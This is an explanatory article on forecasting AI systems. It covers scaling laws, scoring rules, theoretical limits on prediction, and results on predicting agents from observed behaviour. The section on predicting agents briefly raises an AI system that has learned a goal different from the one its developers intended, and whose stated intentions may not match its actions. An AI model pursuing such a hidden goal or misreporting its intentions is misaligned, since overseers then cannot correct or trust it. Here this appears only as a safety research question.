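# Forecasting AI systems: bounded predictions, open-ended predictions and their track record

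## What can be forecast about AI, and how forecasts are scored

AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence systems will do, how well they will perform and how fast they will improve. Developers do it before paying to train a new model, companies before offering a system to customers, and governments when writing rules that have to last for several years. Some of their questions are much more open-ended than others. Anyone with access to a language model can answer "What score will this model get on this test?" by running the test, and the model's results on similar tests are a good guide beforehand. Answering "What will AI be able to do in ten years?" requires guessing at future inventions, budgets and laws, and at how much of the research AI itself will be doing by then.

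A prediction of a test score is a bounded forecast because the forecaster fixes the system or quantity, the conditions, the measure and the end date in advance. A prediction about AI in ten years is an open-ended forecast because it concerns a process that can change its own inputs, goals or range of outcomes. Most forecasts about AI fall between the two.

### From one query to the whole field

People try to predict how a finished AI system will behave on given inputs, how a planned training run will turn out, and where the field as a whole will go. Forecasts about a finished system can draw on test results, and forecasts about a planned training run can draw on smaller trial runs. Forecasts about the field rely on past trends and a good deal of judgement.

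Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, put all of these on one scale. At one end is a single user's query to a single system, and at the other are the capabilities and safety problems of AI as a whole several years ahead. In between are one trip in a self-driving car, the test results of a large model that a company has yet to train, and the working hours that a software firm will save in six months with an AI assistant. They describe every case by its tasks, systems, users, horizon (how far ahead the prediction reaches) and "validity indicator", a measurable outcome such as correctness, safety or response time.

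The validity indicator matters because a forecaster can often predict whether an output will be good without predicting the output itself. For example, a company that asks a language model for a marketing speech needs to know whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid offensive content and sell the product. A forecast of the exact text would defeat the purpose, because the company wants original wording.

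Average performance is not enough to predict when a particular system will work. Zhou and colleagues imagine six self-driving systems that all have an average performance of 62.5%. System A does worse as the road gets more winding, and system B does worse as the fog thickens. Two more are affected by both conditions, and the last two fail in no pattern that a simple formula can capture. The owner of system A can check the route on a map before deciding whether to set out. Zhou and colleagues call the conditions under which a system will predictably work its validity envelope.

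Zhou had already tested the idea on four versions of GPT-3, which were asked to convert messy data into a standard format. Before each model ran, a small separate program estimated its chance of success from features of the task and the model. Rejecting every task with an estimated chance below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. This raised the share of answers that were correct from 55.2% to 69.2%. A system that always fails is perfectly predictable, so Zhou and colleagues want buyers and developers to weigh predictability against performance.

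### What makes a forecast bounded

In *What can be forecast?*, a section of their forecasting textbook, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos name three factors that make some things easier to predict than others: how well people understand the causes, how much data they have, and whether the forecast can affect the outcome. Electricity demand is usually easy to predict because temperature drives most of it, long records exist, and a published forecast does little to change how much power people use. Exchange rates are much harder, and predicting whether one will rise or fall tomorrow is about as accurate as tossing a coin. Data is plentiful, but the causes are poorly understood, and a well-publicised forecast that a currency will rise leads buyers to pay more for it at once.

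For AI, fixing the conditions means specifying the model version, the tools and computing power it may use, and the number of attempts it gets. The measure also needs a scoring rule, and the forecast needs a date. If these are vague, two honest people can look at the same outcome and disagree about who was right.

Even a precisely worded question can be about a process with feedback, in which the outcome affects its own causes. Unlike a model's score on a test, progress in AI has this kind of feedback, because better systems attract more investment and help write the code for their successors. An error in forecasting one year's progress therefore leads to errors about the causes of the next year's progress.

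All this is a matter of degree. If "this model" in the question about the test score is replaced with "the best model next December", the forecaster must also guess who will train what. If "this test" is then replaced with "the hardest test then in use", the forecaster no longer has a fixed measure either. A longer horizon alone can make a question more open-ended. Another section of the same textbook, OTexts' *Determining what to forecast*, says that forecasts for one month, six months and ten years ahead will require different types of model.

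A forecast can be open-ended even when its subject is small. One case in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* is a person's growing dependence on a single chatbot. The person learns from each success and failure and asks for different things next time, so the chatbot's outputs change its later inputs.

### Smooth averages and abrupt abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, gave an early account of this divide in language models. A model's loss, its average error in predicting the next piece of text, falls smoothly as developers increase computing power, data and model size. A fitted formula called a scaling law describes this relationship well enough for developers to plan around it. Particular abilities are much harder to predict. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather,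 where seasonal averages are easier to predict than any given day. One task is a tiny part of what a model does, and performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes slowly.

The paper gives three examples. In the GPT-3 family, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a common measure of its size) got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on a broad multiple-choice exam, where guessing gets 25%, while the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. In a set of Google models that write computer programs, the share of programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% when model size roughly doubled, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold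 increase.

Some of these cases are stronger than others. The two Gopher figures come from models that differ nearly fiftyfold in size, so the ability may have risen quite steadily in between. Ganguli and colleagues also took all three cases from published results, and did not ask anyone to predict the large models' results from the small ones and then count the misses. The charts do show that a straight line through the small models' results would have given badly wrong predictions, but a better method might have been more accurate.

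Their other argument is that people can type anything into a language model, so an ability may stay unknown until somebody happens to ask for it. This holds regardless of the shape of any curve. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players soon found that the right inputs would get it to discuss any topic. A developer may therefore know a finished model's loss precisely and still be unaware of much that it can do.

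Forecasts about AI can also affect what they forecast, somewhat as exchange-rate forecasts do. Ganguli and colleagues argue that scaling laws make investment in large models less risky, and so encourage companies to build them. This investment also speeds up the arrival of capabilities that scaling laws don't predict.

The models in that paper are now old, but the division has lasted. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, finds that most predictions about neural networks hold only in settings closely related to those researchers observed. He counts scaling laws among the few exceptions, since they have held across many orders of magnitude. He also points out that researchers have no general way to tell when an input is too unlike the training data for a model to handle reliably. Even a forecast about a finished system therefore needs a stated scope, meaning the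 inputs, conditions and dates it is meant to cover.

### Chance, ignorance and dates

A forecaster can be unsure because the outcome is partly random, or because they lack facts that would settle it. For example, a forecaster who knows that a coin is weighted to land heads 70% of the time still cannot be sure how the next toss will land. If they have never seen the coin, they also don't know how it is weighted, but they could estimate that closely from a few hundred practice tosses.

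It is often hard to tell which of the two is at work, since what looks like chance may turn out to have a pattern. Zhou and colleagues allow for this by fixing a family of prediction methods and a budget of data, computing power and time, and defining unpredictability as the best average score that any method within those limits can reach. Unpredictability therefore depends on who is forecasting, and an engineer with a model's training records may foresee what an outsider cannot. However, *On the Limits of Prediction* (2026) finds that a more complex model cannot compensate when the available information contains nothing about the outcome at a given horizon.

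Forecasters predicting when something will happen usually spread their uncertainty over many years but report a single date, which they can choose in more than one way. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 47% thinly over later decades. The mode, or most likely single year, is 2027, even though the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the milestone will not arrive that year. The median, the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, falls in 2030. Both dates are correct summaries of the same forecast.

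Confusion between a forecast's median and its most likely year has caused trouble in public. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, appeared in April 2025, when lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the team kept the story in 2027 because that was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland recalled that the whole team saw 2027 as at or near the most likely year.

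Several newspapers later reported that the forecast had moved later. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained that the articles compared the old mode with different kinds of figures, such as a new median or the output of a new model with every setting at its middle value. The forecast did move later when medians are compared with medians. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, went from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026.

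A forecast date also needs its conditions stated. The same group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives dates that assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies choose to slow down, a late arrival would not count against the forecast. Stating this assumption makes the forecast clearer but also harder to score, because someone has to judge whether the assumption held.

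### Scoring a probability

The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose Ruth gives a 10% chance that an AI system will win a certain programming contest this year, and Omar gives 30%. If the system wins, Ruth scores (0.10 − 1)², or 0.81, and Omar scores (0.30 − 1)², or 0.49. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would score 0.25 whether the system won or lost.

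So both did worse than a coin flip, and Ruth did worst. It would be rash to conclude that she is the worst forecaster. Events with a 10% chance do happen, and a single one cannot show whether 10% was the right number. Averages over many similar events are more informative:

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Average if such events happen 10% of the time | Average if they happen 30% of the time |
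|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (Ruth) | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 30% (Omar) | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 50% (coin flip) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If events of some kind happen with frequency *p* and a forecaster always gives them probability *f*, the average score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The first term is due to chance, and no forecaster can remove it. For the weighted coin it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which Zhou and colleagues give as the best possible score. The second term is the forecaster's own error, and it is zero only when *f* equals *p*. Forecasters therefore cannot expect to improve their scores by stating a probability higher or lower than the one they believe.

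Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events occur. For example, about one in ten of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance will happen. A forecaster can be well calibrated but not very useful if she gives every event the same probability, the overall average, because her forecasts don't show which events are more likely. Forecasts therefore also need to be compared with a baseline, a simple rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues" that a forecaster ought to beat.

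An experiment by Burnell and colleagues, reported in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, shows how much the choice of baseline matters. They predicted whether AI agents in a competition would succeed at navigation tasks, and scored the predictions so that lower is better. Always predicting the more common result with certainty scored 0.453. Giving every attempt the overall success rate scored 0.248, hardly better than a coin flip, and giving each agent its own past success rate scored 0.176. A trained model that also used all the task features scored 0.148. That is a 40% improvement over using the overall rate, but only 16% over using the agents' own records, which anyone could look up.

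With enough questions, such scores can separate skilled forecasters from lucky ones. Tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions, used them to identify the people known as superforecasters. Skill is harder to measure on rare events. If a disaster has a true chance of 1%, a forecaster who says 1% will average a score of 0.0099 and one who says 0.1% will average 0.00998. Telling the two apart would take a vast number of questions, even though their estimates differ tenfold. Long-range questions about AI are also hard to score because a ten-year forecast produces only one score, after ten years, and people may dispute even that if the question was loosely worded.

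## Theoretical arguments about the limits of prediction

Several writers have argued that some facts about AI are unpredictable in principle, however good a forecaster's methods and however much data or computing power they have. Most of these arguments establish something, but often less than people conclude from them.

### Predicting a smarter agent

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a short proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a system smarter than any person will do, even if they know its final goals. It runs as follows:

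1. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of such a system.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the system.
4. The system is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The idea predates the proof. In 1993, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote that writers who tried to extrapolate technology had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future". "Vinge's Principle" now refers to the claim that a lesser intelligence cannot accurately predict all the decisions of a greater one.

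The proof rules out predicting all of a smarter system's decisions, but many single decisions remain predictable. A beginner at chess, for example, can often predict that a grandmaster will take an undefended queen. The proof also assumes that the person works unaided. An engineer with an exact copy of the system could give the copy the same inputs, fix any random choices to match, and read off the decision without becoming any smarter.

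A bigger gap in the argument is that outcomes can be predictable even when actions are not. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines trying to guess the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, and of a lesser grandmaster called Mr. G. An amateur can only guess the best move he can see himself, so he makes the same guess for both players. But if he believes Kasparov is the better player, he still expects Kasparov to win. Chess ratings can be used to calculate the expected score, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect about 76% of the points. The calculation uses only past results, so someone who has never learned the rules could do it.

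Yampolskiy accepts the distinction. He writes that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which moves it would make but could predict that it would try to win. He also grants that statistical predictions about a smarter system can be better than random.

Chess is an unusually easy case for predicting outcomes, because everyone knows the players' goal and a game has only three possible results. Yampolskiy points out that outside chess, people may know a system's goal only vaguely, and many routes to a goal have harmful side effects. A forecast that a system will succeed may therefore be correct but leave out what people most wanted to know. A smarter agent might also use facts that nobody else knows. A tenth-century general could have predicted that a twentieth-century army would beat his own, but not that it would attack from the air.

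Some constraints would remain even then. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who argued that the laws of physics exclude many futures, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expected competing agents to behave in some ways as economics predicts. Bostrom also suggested working out which values the makers of a superintelligence would hold, since the superintelligence's values would shape the world. This helps only if the makers give it the values they intend.

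### Undecidability and irreducibility

Other arguments start from the fact that an AI system is a computer program. *The Problem of Prediction in Artificial Intelligence and Synthetic Biology* (Bianchini, 2018) describes the halting problem as a hard logical obstacle to predicting programs. The problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no general method can do this.

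No program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or loop for ever. Suppose that a program H could. A programmer could then write a second program that runs H on the second program's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts, looping for ever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "loops". H would be wrong about this program either way, so H cannot exist. Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. "Never produces a harmful output" is such a property, so no method can correctly check it for every program.

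Even when no general method can decide a property for every program, people can still check it for some programs. For example, anyone can see that a program consisting of the single instruction "print hello" will stop. Engineers can also restrict themselves to kinds of program whose properties they know how to prove, which is the basis of formal verification.

The theorems also concern idealised machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so without outside interference it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. An observer with enough time could find out which. This is even easier to determine for a language model, because it does a limited amount of calculation for each token (a word or piece of a word) and stops at a set length.

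Some questions about AI systems are decidable in principle but would take too long to answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a language model has about 10^470 possible inputs of 100 tokens. Trying them all would settle whether any of them leads the model to produce a forbidden sentence, but there are far too many to try. For real AI systems, the obstacle is usually the amount of computation required, and a proof about all possible programs adds little to that.

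An end date also makes a question decidable. There may be no general method for answering "Will this agent ever delete the files?" if the agent has unlimited time and memory, but "Will it delete them within its first million steps on this input?" can be answered by running the agent for a million steps. This is hardly a forecast, however, if the answer arrives only when the files are deleted.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the term computational irreducibility. As Bianchini explains it, an observer can simulate every step of an irreducible process but has no shortcut to the result. In a related remark, Turing wrote in 1950 that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not done enough calculation to know what to expect.

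A developer can work around irreducibility by running a copy of the system before releasing it. But the copy needs the same inputs as the original, and Bianchini argues that AI systems work in open-ended surroundings, where an indefinite number of variables can affect what they do. This method also can't predict what the AI industry will have invented by 2030, because nobody can run a copy of the whole industry.

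Forecasters can also make less detailed predictions. Yampolskiy cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. They found that some irreducible processes become predictable when described on a larger scale, without the small details. An irreducible process can therefore have predictable averages, much as a language model's loss is easier to predict than its particular abilities. This does not guarantee that any given measure of AI will be predictable.

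### Inventions that nobody can list

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the future course of history. He reasoned that history is strongly affected by the growth of knowledge, which nobody can predict by scientific methods. People cannot know today, he argued, what they will discover only tomorrow.

Popper's premise concerns the content of a discovery. It seems to apply clearly to AI research, because a forecaster who could fully describe the method that will replace today's language models would already have invented it. But forecasters often need only a discovery's date or effects. A mathematician can give a 30% chance that someone will prove a certain conjecture by 2030 without any idea how the proof will go. Popper himself allowed for predictions of what will happen under stated conditions, for example in economics.

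The biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues argue that a forecaster sometimes cannot even list the possible outcomes. Scientific American's *The Limits of Scientific Prediction* applies this argument to the economy. It makes sense to give probabilities to a coin toss because everyone knows the coin will land heads or tails. Inventions are different because they put old things to completely new uses. Listing every combination of existing goods would not help, since nobody knows which of their features will turn out to be useful. On this argument, there can be no meaningful probabilities without a list of outcomes.

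Kauffman and Roli argue in *Biology, not physics, holds the key to reality* that nobody could have foreseen some evolutionary changes, even in principle. Their main example is the swim bladder, an organ that controls buoyancy in fish and evolved from lungs. Some early bony fish had lungs, which helped supply oxygen and also happened to affect how well the fish floated. Biologists can explain the change afterwards, but a list of the uses of a lung drawn up beforehand would probably not have included controlling buoyancy.

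Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, argue that current AI systems, mainly large language models, are unpredictable to some extent but not "unprestatable". They use that word only for processes in which the set of possibilities itself changes unpredictably, and their examples are the biosphere and some human art.

This might apply to a language model, whose possible outputs form a finite, though very long, list because its vocabulary is fixed and its outputs have a maximum length. Every book that people will write in the next century is on a list of the same kind, so this alone would not separate machines from people. Nobody can list what readers will do with the text, so the important distinction for forecasting is between a model's outputs and the economy around it. The older argument about inventions covers new AI products, and new uses for them, whether or not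 a language model can be truly creative.

The argument is much stronger against forecasts of specific inventions than against forecasts of totals and averages, because a forecaster can choose a question whose possible answers are all known in advance. For example, "Will a kind of product that nobody sells today earn more than $10 billion a year by 2035?" can be answered yes or no without describing the product. Similarly, the possible scores on a test marked from 0 to 100 are known, whatever methods future developers invent.

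The rate of invention may be regular. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) describes a mathematical model of what Kauffman calls the adjacent possible, the set of things one step away from what exists, which expands as people explore it. The model yields Heaps' law, in which the number of different items grows in proportion to *n* to the power *β*, where *n* is the total number of items. If *β* is 0.5, a reader who gets through a hundred times as much text will meet ten times as many different words, but the law doesn't predict which words they will be.

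One weakness specific to forecasts of totals is that the measure may stop mattering. *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018) adopts a classification of novelties by whether they fit the existing model of a system, force a change in the model, or force a change in the "meta-model", the concepts used to build models. A higher score on an old test fits the existing model. If AI systems begin doing a kind of work that no test covers, the old score may keep rising as predicted while people lose interest in it.

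### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts can help bring about what they predict, as scaling laws do by encouraging investment. They can also prevent it, as when a prediction of disaster persuades a government to pass a law that averts the disaster. The forecaster will then seem to have been wrong, even though the warning was useful.

A forecast that affects its own outcome can still be correct if the forecaster allows for the effect. Suppose that spending on data centres would grow by 20% next year if nobody published a forecast, and that each percentage point in a published forecast adds half a point of growth. A forecaster who publishes 20% will see growth of 30%. If she knows how investors will react, she can publish 40%, and growth will be 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40%. But she has to know the reaction quite accurately. If each point really adds 0.6 points, the only correct forecast is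 50%. If each adds a full point, no published figure can be right, because actual growth will always be 20 points higher.

In the extreme case, a person who hears a prediction is determined to do the opposite, so no prediction announced to them can be right, even if the forecaster knows everything about them. The proof that the halting problem is undecidable uses the same construction. Some philosophers have concluded from this "paradox of predictability" that even a fully deterministic universe is unpredictable, but *Free will and the paradox of predictability* (Syrakos, 2023) disputes this. A forecaster can avoid the problem by sealing the prediction in an envelope, but a government can't use a sealed forecast to decide on a law.

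AI may be making the feedback stronger. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) argues that researchers now measure culture with the same technology that developers use to build AI agents, and that those agents are changing culture on a large scale. The paper concludes that measurements have become more precise while forecasts have become worse, and compares this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. The cultural version is only an analogy, since it does not follow from the mathematics of quantum mechanics as Heisenberg's principle does. As the data centre example shows, whether feedback ruins a forecast depends on how strong the feedback is and how well the forecaster understands it.

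### What past behaviour reveals about future behaviour

Safety testers face a more practical version of the problem. They have watched an AI system act in one environment and want to know what it will do in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out exactly how much the observations can reveal, given these assumptions:

- The system acts as if it has a world model, a set of rules about causes and effects, and chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. Utility is a score from 0 to 1.
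- The observer cannot see the world model. She sees the situations, the decisions and their results in the original environment, with unlimited data and with every decision tried at least sometimes.
- The world model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the original environment. Bellot and colleagues call this grounding.
- The rules contain no feedback loops.

The first assumption has some support. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) proved in *General agents need world models* that any agent able to generalise to goals with many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Their proof covered environments the agent can observe completely, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that observe only part of their environment.

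Bellot and colleagues then define the preference gap as the expected utility of one decision minus that of another, according to the system's world model under the new conditions. If the gap is above zero in every world model that fits the observations, the observer can rule out the second decision. A system is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

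The running example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. Patients come in five equally common types, which the observer cannot tell apart, and have blood pressure at level 0 or 1. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to level 1. The table shows two world models that fit the training data equally well (1 means the patient recovers).

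| Patient type | Level in training | Training: A | Training: B | With drug, model 1: A | With drug, model 1: B | With drug, model 2: A | With drug, model 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Share who recover | | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

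An AI with model 1 will choose B for patients on the drug, and an AI with model 2 will choose A. The training data cannot show which model an AI has. Types 1 and 4 were already at level 1, so their results carry over. The other 60% of patients were never at level 1 in training, so a world model can contain any result for them. With the drug, B's recovery rate could be anywhere from 40% to 100%, and A's from 20% to 80%. The preference gap of B over A lies between −0.4 and 0.8, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

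This would change if the new conditions were more familiar. Suppose that 80% of the training patients had been at level 1, and that all of these recovered on B but only half on A. With the drug, at least 80% would recover on B and at most 60% on A (the 40% already seen plus the unseen 20%). B does better under every world model that fits the data, so the observer can rule out A without knowing which world model the AI has. In general, if a share *p* of the training cases already met the new condition, and B's recovery rate among them was higher than A's by *g*, the smallest possible gap between B and A overall is *pg* − (1 − *p*). The first term is the observed cases' contribution to the gap, and the second is the most that the unseen cases could reduce it.

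Bellot and colleagues prove that whenever the smallest possible gap is not above zero, there are world models that fit all the observations but lead to different decisions, so better analysis of the same data cannot determine which decision the system will make. Observing the system in several environments can narrow the range of possible gaps.

So far the AI has been told exactly what changed. Suppose instead that it is told only that something about blood pressure is different at a new hospital. Its world model might treat this as a reversal, with every patient who was at level 0 now at level 1 and vice versa. Then no patient's past result carries over. A world model in which everyone recovers on A and nobody on B would fit the training data perfectly, and so would one with the opposite results. The preference gap can therefore be as low as −1 or as high as 1, the same range as before any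 observations. Bellot and colleagues prove that, whatever the data, even unlimited observation of past behaviour cannot rule out any decision when the shift in conditions is completely unspecified.

Partial information helps a little. If the AI and the observer know that 90% of the new patients will be at level 1, compared with 40% in training, B's advantage over A cannot fall below −0.55. This bound is tighter than −1 but still doesn't rule out A.

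Loosening the assumptions weakens the bound. In the example of the second drug, the lowest possible gap of B over A was −0.4. It falls to −0.55 if the AI's beliefs about the training environment may be slightly wrong, and to −0.64 if the AI pursues a goal of its own that agrees with the recorded measure at least 90% of the time when that measure shows a good result. If the observer knows nothing about how the two goals are related, it falls to −1. This last case matters for safety because a system may have learned a different goal from the one its developers intended. Some questions about motives cannot be answered from behaviour alone, even in the original environment. For example, an observer cannot tell whether a system "intends" to be fair, in the sense of expecting the same result for a person had that person belonged to another group.

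In these theorems, "unpredictable" means only that the observer cannot rule anything out for certain, when bizarre world models count equally with sensible ones. A forecaster who thinks some world models are more likely than others can still give odds, and might well do better than chance. She could also ask the system what it would do, although Bellot and colleagues doubt that its answer would always match its actions. The theorems also assume that there is no feedback, which is a more serious weakness because many systems affect the conditions in which they later act.

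Other recent papers reach similar conclusions through different arguments. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that observing how an agent acts is not enough to identify its world model. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) shows that when an agent performs below its best, no number of observed episodes can in general determine how much of the shortfall comes from errors in its world model. This is because the answer may depend entirely on actions that the agent never tried.

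### Which forecasts the arguments limit

A hospital makes a bounded forecast if it keeps one version of the medical AI and predicts which of two treatments the AI will choose next month for patients like those in its training data. Undecidability does not prevent this forecast, because each decision takes a limited time. The impossibility of listing future inventions does not prevent it either, because there are only two treatments. Because of irreducibility, the hospital may have to run a copy of the system, which costs money but gives an answer. If the AI were much smarter than the doctors, they might be unable to predict every choice by their own reasoning, but they could still estimate how many patients will recover.

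The theorems of Bellot and colleagues limit bounded forecasts. If the hospital extends the scope to patients on a new drug, the question still has only two answers and a fixed date, but the old observations may no longer show which answer is more likely. The same problem can arise with any finished system under distribution shift, when the conditions of use differ from those of the tests. The remedy is to find out what will change and test the system under the new conditions first.

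Popper's argument and the argument that future inventions can't be listed in advance apply only to open-ended forecasts, such as how AI will change medicine by 2036. Feedback, in which reactions to a forecast change the outcome, mostly affects open-ended forecasts too, since hospitals, investors and regulators will all act on what they expect AI to do. It can also affect a bounded forecast about a system still in development, because a company that reads a low forecast of its next model's test score may train the model harder for that test.

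## Training experiments: predicting large models from small ones

A large language model usually costs too much to train more than once, so developers cannot find the best design by trial and error at full size. Instead they train many small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the model they plan to build. This forecast is bounded, and developers can check it when training ends.

### Fitting a scaling law

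The best-known scaling law comes from the AI developer DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wanted to know how to divide a fixed computing budget between a bigger model and more training text. They worked as follows:

1. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text, and recorded the final loss of each.
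2. They chose a formula for the loss with five unknown constants.
3. A computer searched for the constants that brought the formula closest to the recorded losses. It started from many different guesses, in case one search got stuck on a poor answer, and gave little weight to outlying runs.
4. They used the result to work out the best size for a model with a much larger budget.
5. They trained that model and compared it with existing ones.

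The formula is:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the predicted loss.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because nobody can know for certain how a text will continue. The fitted value was 1.69.
- A/N^a is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, with A = 406.4 and a = 0.34.
- B/D^b is the extra loss due to the limited amount of training, with B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

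For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, N^a is about 4,870 and D^b about 2,520. The size term is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083, and the data term is 410.7/2,520, or 0.163. Adding 1.69 gives a loss of about 1.94. Since e^−1.94 is 0.14, such a model assigns the correct next token a probability of roughly 14%, compared with 18% for an ideal predictor.

These are the figures for Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained as a test. Its earlier model Gopher had used about the same computing power on 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. The formula therefore predicted that Chinchilla would be the better model despite being a quarter of the size. Chinchilla did beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, and it scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with Gopher's 60%.

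Because the exponents are small, halving the size term takes nearly eight times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about twelve times as much text.

An earlier scaling law, published by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, misled developers. Kaplan's team recommended that a developer with ten times the computing power make the model 5.5 times bigger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. They trace the difference partly to the learning rate, a setting that controls how much the model changes at each step. Developers usually lower it over the course of training, but Kaplan's team used one schedule for runs of every length, which made training on less text look worse than it was. Many of the models they trained were also very small. By 2022 several companies had trained huge models on about 300 billion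 tokens, far too little for their size. The loss fell smoothly in both studies, so a smooth curve does not guarantee that the recommendations based on it are right.

### How far the curve extends

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best balance of model size and training data in three ways, which roughly agreed within the range of their experiments. For a model with 400 million parameters, two of the methods gave optimal amounts of 7.7 billion and 9.2 billion tokens, but for a model with a trillion parameters their estimates were much further apart, at 26.5 trillion and 94.1 trillion. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers who later revisited the analysis found its stated margins of error implausibly narrow.

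A formula can describe past runs very well and still forecast poorly. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, showed this with DeepMind's data. When they fitted the Chinchilla formula to all the runs, it matched even the largest ones. They then fitted it only to smaller runs and used it to predict runs that took up to 50 times as much computing power as any in the fit. These predictions were clearly worse, and their errors grew with the gap in computing power.

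Li and Maddison instead propose a simplified mathematical model of training as a series of noisy steps towards lower loss. Their formula also accounts for batch size, the amount of text a language model processes before each adjustment. It predicted results better than the Chinchilla formula for runs with up to 1,000 times the computing power of those used to fit it. The largest language model in these tests had 2 billion parameters, so the formula may not be as accurate for the largest commercial models.

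Long extrapolations are fragile mainly because small runs contain little information about E, the loss that would remain however large the model became. Suppose that two researchers fit slightly different curves to noisy results from the same small models, where C is computing power and the smallest run has C = 1:

| Computing power | Curve 1: 1.7 + 1.3/C^0.15 | Curve 2: 1.2 + 1.8/C^0.10 |
|---|---|---|
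| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.62 | 2.63 |
| 100 | 2.35 | 2.34 |
| 100,000 | 1.93 | 1.77 |

If the largest small run has C = 100, the curves differ by less than 0.02 everywhere in the data. At C = 100,000 they differ by 0.16, which is three times the gap in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla under DeepMind's formula.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in real models. They fitted several scaling laws, each to a separate sample of 128 runs. The laws agreed near the data, but their values of E varied widely.

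They also explain why other researchers had found scaling laws unreliable in small models. A developer has to choose many settings before training, such as the learning rate, and small models are very sensitive to them. For models of 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% for models of 134 million. With 4 combinations per model size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, a law appeared but gave imprecise forecasts, and it was accurate only with 256. Such an extensive search is practical because tiny models need so little compute. They calculate that one run of a billion-parameter model uses as much compute as 65,536 runs of a 4-million-parameter model.

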